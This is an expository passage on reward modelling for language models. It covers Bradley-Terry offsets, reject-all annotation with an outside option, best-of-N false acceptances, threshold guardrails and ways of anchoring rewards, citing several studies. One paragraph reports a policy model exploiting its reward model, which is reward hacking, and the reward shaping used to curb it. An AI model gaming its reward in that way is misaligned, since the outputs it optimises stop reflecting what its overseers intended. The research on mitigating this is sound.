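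Comparing rewards between prompts is therefore risky. As *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out, a response that gets a reward of 4 on one prompt may be no better than a response that gets a reward of 2 on another.

In practice the offsets between prompts aren't completely arbitrary, because the same network scores every prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled 1,512 human-rated responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest rewards. With each of six open reward models, the selected responses had an average helpfulness between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. *Poolwise* then subtracted from each reward the average reward of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was 0.15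 to 0.33 points for the three models trained on pairwise preferences, so their offsets must have contained some information about quality, although the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require it.

That information helps to rank responses across prompts, but it doesn't show how high a reward must be for a response to be acceptable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration layer, which converts rewards into probabilities, for uses such as safety gating. A developer could fit this layer to a sample of responses labelled acceptable or unacceptable. But if the offsets still vary between prompts, a single conversion formula will be too lenient for some and too strict for others.

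### The least bad of N responses

Best-of-N always returns the candidate that the reward model scores highest, even if every candidate is bad. If each response to a hard prompt has a 1% chance of being acceptable, there is a 72% chance that none of 32 samples is acceptable.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tests a Bradley-Terry reward on 500 role-play questions, each with five to ten responses that annotators labelled good, normal or bad. The response with the highest reward was bad for 46% of the questions, compared with 69% for a random choice. Some questions may have had only bad responses.

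A threshold lets the system return nothing, but it also introduces false acceptances, in which an unacceptable response scores above the threshold. Sampling more responses makes a false acceptance more likely. Suppose a reward model wrongly accepts 5% of unacceptable responses, and its errors are independent. If every response to a prompt is unacceptable, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 5% with one sample and 81% with 32.

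### Letting annotators reject every response

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, supply the missing zero point by changing the annotation task so that the annotator either picks the best response or rejects all of them. Economists call the option to reject them all an outside option, and Rho and Lee take their formula from Daniel McFadden's work on how people choose between alternatives.

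They assume that the annotator perceives each response's value with independent Gumbel noise, as in the derivation of the Bradley-Terry model. Rejecting everything also has a value, C, which can differ between prompts, plus its own Gumbel noise. The annotator picks whichever option seems best. If R_i is the value of response i minus C, the probabilities are

P(choose i) = e^(R_i)/(1 + sum of e^(R_j))

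P(reject all) = 1/(1 + sum of e^(R_j))

where each sum covers all the responses on offer. Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm gives

R_i = log[P(choose i)/P(reject all)]

Adding a constant to every R would change these probabilities, so the data now determine the zero point of R. The developer fits R directly by maximum likelihood and does not need to estimate C.

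Rho and Lee treat a response as acceptable if R is above 0. An annotator who sees only one response accepts it with probability sigmoid(R), so a response counts as acceptable if annotators would accept it more than half the time. A developer who wants 90% acceptance would need R above 2.2.

### Comparison with independent labels

For two responses, the reject-all model has the same relative weights as the independent-label model, except that it leaves out the "both approved" outcome. The weights are 1 for rejecting both, e^a for choosing A and e^b for choosing B, where a and b are the two values of R. For the strong pair, with approval odds of 4 and 1.5, the probability of rejecting both is 0.15 under the reject-all model and 0.08 under independent labels.

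However, an annotator who would accept both responses still has to pick one, so their judgment stays in the data, whereas crossing out "both" would discard it. The three weights can still be right under the Gumbel assumption because the annotator compares both responses with the same noisy threshold. They are therefore more likely to reject both in a strict moment and to accept both in a lenient one.

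| Which responses meet the annotator's standard | Independent labels | Reject-all model |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| B only | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The approval probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B in both columns. The models differ only in how strongly the two approvals are correlated. A developer could find out which model is closer to the truth by asking some annotators whether they approve of each response separately, and asking others to pick one response or reject both.

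If the approvals really are independent, fitting the reject-all model makes responses look too good. Let q be the probability that an annotator who would accept both responses picks A. The fitted value for A is then

R_A = a + log(1 + q e^b)

Suppose annotators accept A 40% of the time and B 80% of the time, and toss a coin when they would accept both. They choose A in 24% of cases and reject both in 12%, so R_A is log 2, or 0.69. The rule would accept A even though annotators reject it 60% of the time.

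The annotation question should therefore match the model.

| Question | Possible answers | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is better? | A or B | Bradley-Terry |
| Which response would you use, if any? | A, B or neither | Reject-all |
| Is this response good enough? (asked about each one) | Yes or no for each | Independent labels |

An answer to the second question shows which of two acceptable responses the annotator prefers, but not whether the other one is good enough. An answer to the third shows whether each response is good enough, but when both are, it doesn't show which one the annotator prefers.

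Neither model handles near-identical responses well. If annotators reject a response half the time, they should reject both of two exact copies about half the time. The reject-all model predicts 33%, and the independent-label model predicts 25%. Rho and Lee acknowledge that closely related responses would need a more complicated noise model.

### The film-review experiment

Rho and Lee tested their method on a simulated task, continuing film reviews from the IMDB website in a positive tone:

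1. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, on 10,000 positive reviews.
2. The model wrote two continuations for each of 12,000 openings taken from negative reviews.
3. A sentiment classifier replaced the human annotators. It scored each continuation from −1 (certainly negative) to 1 (certainly positive), and rejecting both had a score of 0.
4. The researchers added Gumbel noise to all three scores and recorded the option with the highest total.
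5. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices and kept 2,000 for evaluation.

The noise was large compared with the range of the scores. Even when both continuations had the lowest possible score, the simulated annotator would pick one of them 42% of the time.

As N rose from 1 to 32, the average quality of the selected continuations improved, but false acceptances rose from 104 to 210. To address this, Rho and Lee generate responses in batches and stop when the best one so far exceeds a threshold. If no response does, the system can return nothing or pass the request to a person.

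They tested two versions, each with up to two batches of 16 responses. The "accelerator" stops as soon as a response has a reward above 0. The "guardrail" uses a threshold that rises with the number of samples, from 0.26 for 4 samples to 0.75 for 32.

To set the guardrail's thresholds, Rho and Lee generated 150 responses to each of 500 prompts. They counted a prompt as hard if a statistical test showed that fewer than 5% of its responses were likely to be acceptable, which in practice meant that at most one of the 150 had a reward above 0. They then pooled the rewards from the hard prompts. If F(r) is the share of these rewards no higher than r, the threshold τ for N samples satisfies

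F(τ)^N = F(0)

This makes the best of N responses as likely to pass the threshold as a single response is to score above 0. However, the calibration relies on the reward model itself to identify hard prompts, so it leaves out any prompt for which the model wrongly accepts many bad responses.

The table gives the results for a budget of 32 samples. The counts add up to 2,000 for each method, although the paper describes a test set of 1,000 prompts.

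| Method | Acceptable, above threshold | Unacceptable, above threshold | Acceptable, below threshold | Unacceptable, below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, threshold 0 | 1,539 | 210 | 74 | 177 |
| Guardrail | 1,053 | 63 | 548 | 336 |
| Accelerator | 1,510 | 225 | 73 | 192 |

The guardrail reduced false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63, but the share of acceptable responses that passed also fell, from 95.4% to 65.7%. The guardrail's higher threshold must explain the drop in false acceptances, because the accelerator used the same batches with a threshold of 0 and had slightly more false acceptances than best-of-32. The accelerator did save time, cutting the average per prompt from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, which the paper reports as a 22% gain.

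These results show that the method can work when its assumptions are true. The simulated annotator followed the reject-all formula exactly and judged only sentiment. Rejecting both responses always had a score of 0, so the standard for acceptability never varied between prompts. Yet that variation is one of Rho and Lee's main reasons for the method. Human annotators may also reject responses for reasons that are harder for a reward model to learn.

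### Keeping the rejections in the data

If annotators rarely reject everything, a developer might be tempted to rebalance the dataset so that rejections are as common as choices of A or B. Rho and Lee warn against this. Let Q be an outcome's share of the original data and H its share after rebalancing, with the subscript 0 for rejections. The fitted value becomes

R_i + log(H_i/Q_i) − log(H_0/Q_0)

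For example, suppose annotators choose A 45% of the time, choose B 45% of the time and reject both 10% of the time. Resampling the training data to make the three outcomes equally common lowers every fitted reward by 1.5. A response that annotators would accept 80% of the time has a true R of 1.39, but its fitted reward would be −0.12, just below the threshold. The ranking stays the same, so accuracy on pairs wouldn't reveal the error. A developer who knows the original shares can calculate the shift and add it back.

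A very high rejection rate means that the language model needs improvement, and a very low one means that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model may be enough.

Deleting all the rejections, the extreme case, makes H_0 zero and the shift infinite, so the data no longer fix a zero point. Wang and colleagues did this for HelpSteer2-Preference. They let annotators answer "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that choosing a winner would be pointless, then excluded all these annotations before training. They also offered no "both equally good" option, because they wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice.

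Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the option to mark both responses unacceptable in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a larger dataset with three to five annotators per pair. They removed a pair if even one annotator chose that option, leaving 40,476 pairs. This makes sense for training a model of relative preference, but it discards the only direct evidence that both responses were unacceptable. Even with those annotations, the reward's zero point would mark a low standard, since a response can be worth comparing without being good enough to use.

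### Other ways to anchor a reward

Developers who already have a Bradley-Terry reward model can compare each reward with others for the same prompt, so that the unknown constant cancels. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, use the 99th percentile of the rewards that a language model's responses to the prompt would receive, estimated from the samples so far. If this benchmark is κ, they assign a response with reward v an acceptance rate of

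min(2 sigmoid(v − κ), 1)

A response one unit below the benchmark has an acceptance rate of 0.54. Sampling stops when the best response reaches a target rate, or when further improvement no longer seems worth the extra sampling. In tests on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, the method needed 15–35% fewer samples than best-of-N to reach the same quality at targets of 0.75 and above. But the benchmark is relative, so if all the responses to a prompt are bad, the 99th percentile is bad too, and the method accepts the least bad response.

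A developer can also compare each response with a fixed reference response. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward in reinforcement learning with

sigmoid(r − r_ref)

which is the Bradley-Terry probability that the response beats the reference. They trained Gemma 2 2B this way and compared it with the model from before reinforcement learning. After a correction for length, it won 70.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, while training on the raw reward led to a win rate of 0.1%, because the language model had learned to exploit the reward model. Rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum, with no reference response, reached 67.0%, so limiting the size of the reward probably explains much of the gain. Beating the reference also shows that a response is good enough only if the reference is.

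A refusal can be a more meaningful reference because it represents the alternative of not answering. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained models to score answers to legal questions based on retrieved documents. When the documents lacked the necessary evidence, the preferred response declined to answer. A developer who trains on such comparisons could require an answer to score higher than a standard refusal to the same question. Franzone and colleagues didn't test that rule, but their best training data improved accuracy on preference pairs by up to 25.6 percentage points.

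Absolute labels give the most direct anchor, and not every response needs one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adds good, normal and bad labels to its nine-grade reward model. Training steers good responses towards grades 7–9, normal ones towards 4–6 and bad ones towards 1–3, and pairs without labels can still contribute their preferences. On RewardBench, the labels reduced the calibration error (the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy) from 10.6% to 5.2%. In the role-play test, where half the training data had labels, the model trained with labels gave its highest score to a bad response for 41% of questions, compared with 44% for the graded model without labels and 46% for Bradley-Terry.

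Modrzejewski and Radzikowski anchor each prompt's average reward to the average human rating of its responses. They split the ordinary regression loss into the error within prompts and the error in each prompt's average, then trained models with and without the second error. Training without it is the value difference regression from the previous section. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, including the averages raised the helpfulness of responses selected across prompts by 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Assigning the averages to the wrong prompts removed the gain. In a separate experiment on HelpSteer2 pairs, the anchored model's selections were 0.180 points better than those of a Bradley-Terry model.

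In the first experiment, the anchored model ranked responses to the same prompt slightly less accurately than the other model (75.3% against 76.1%). A developer who chose between them by pairwise accuracy would have picked the model that selected worse responses across prompts.
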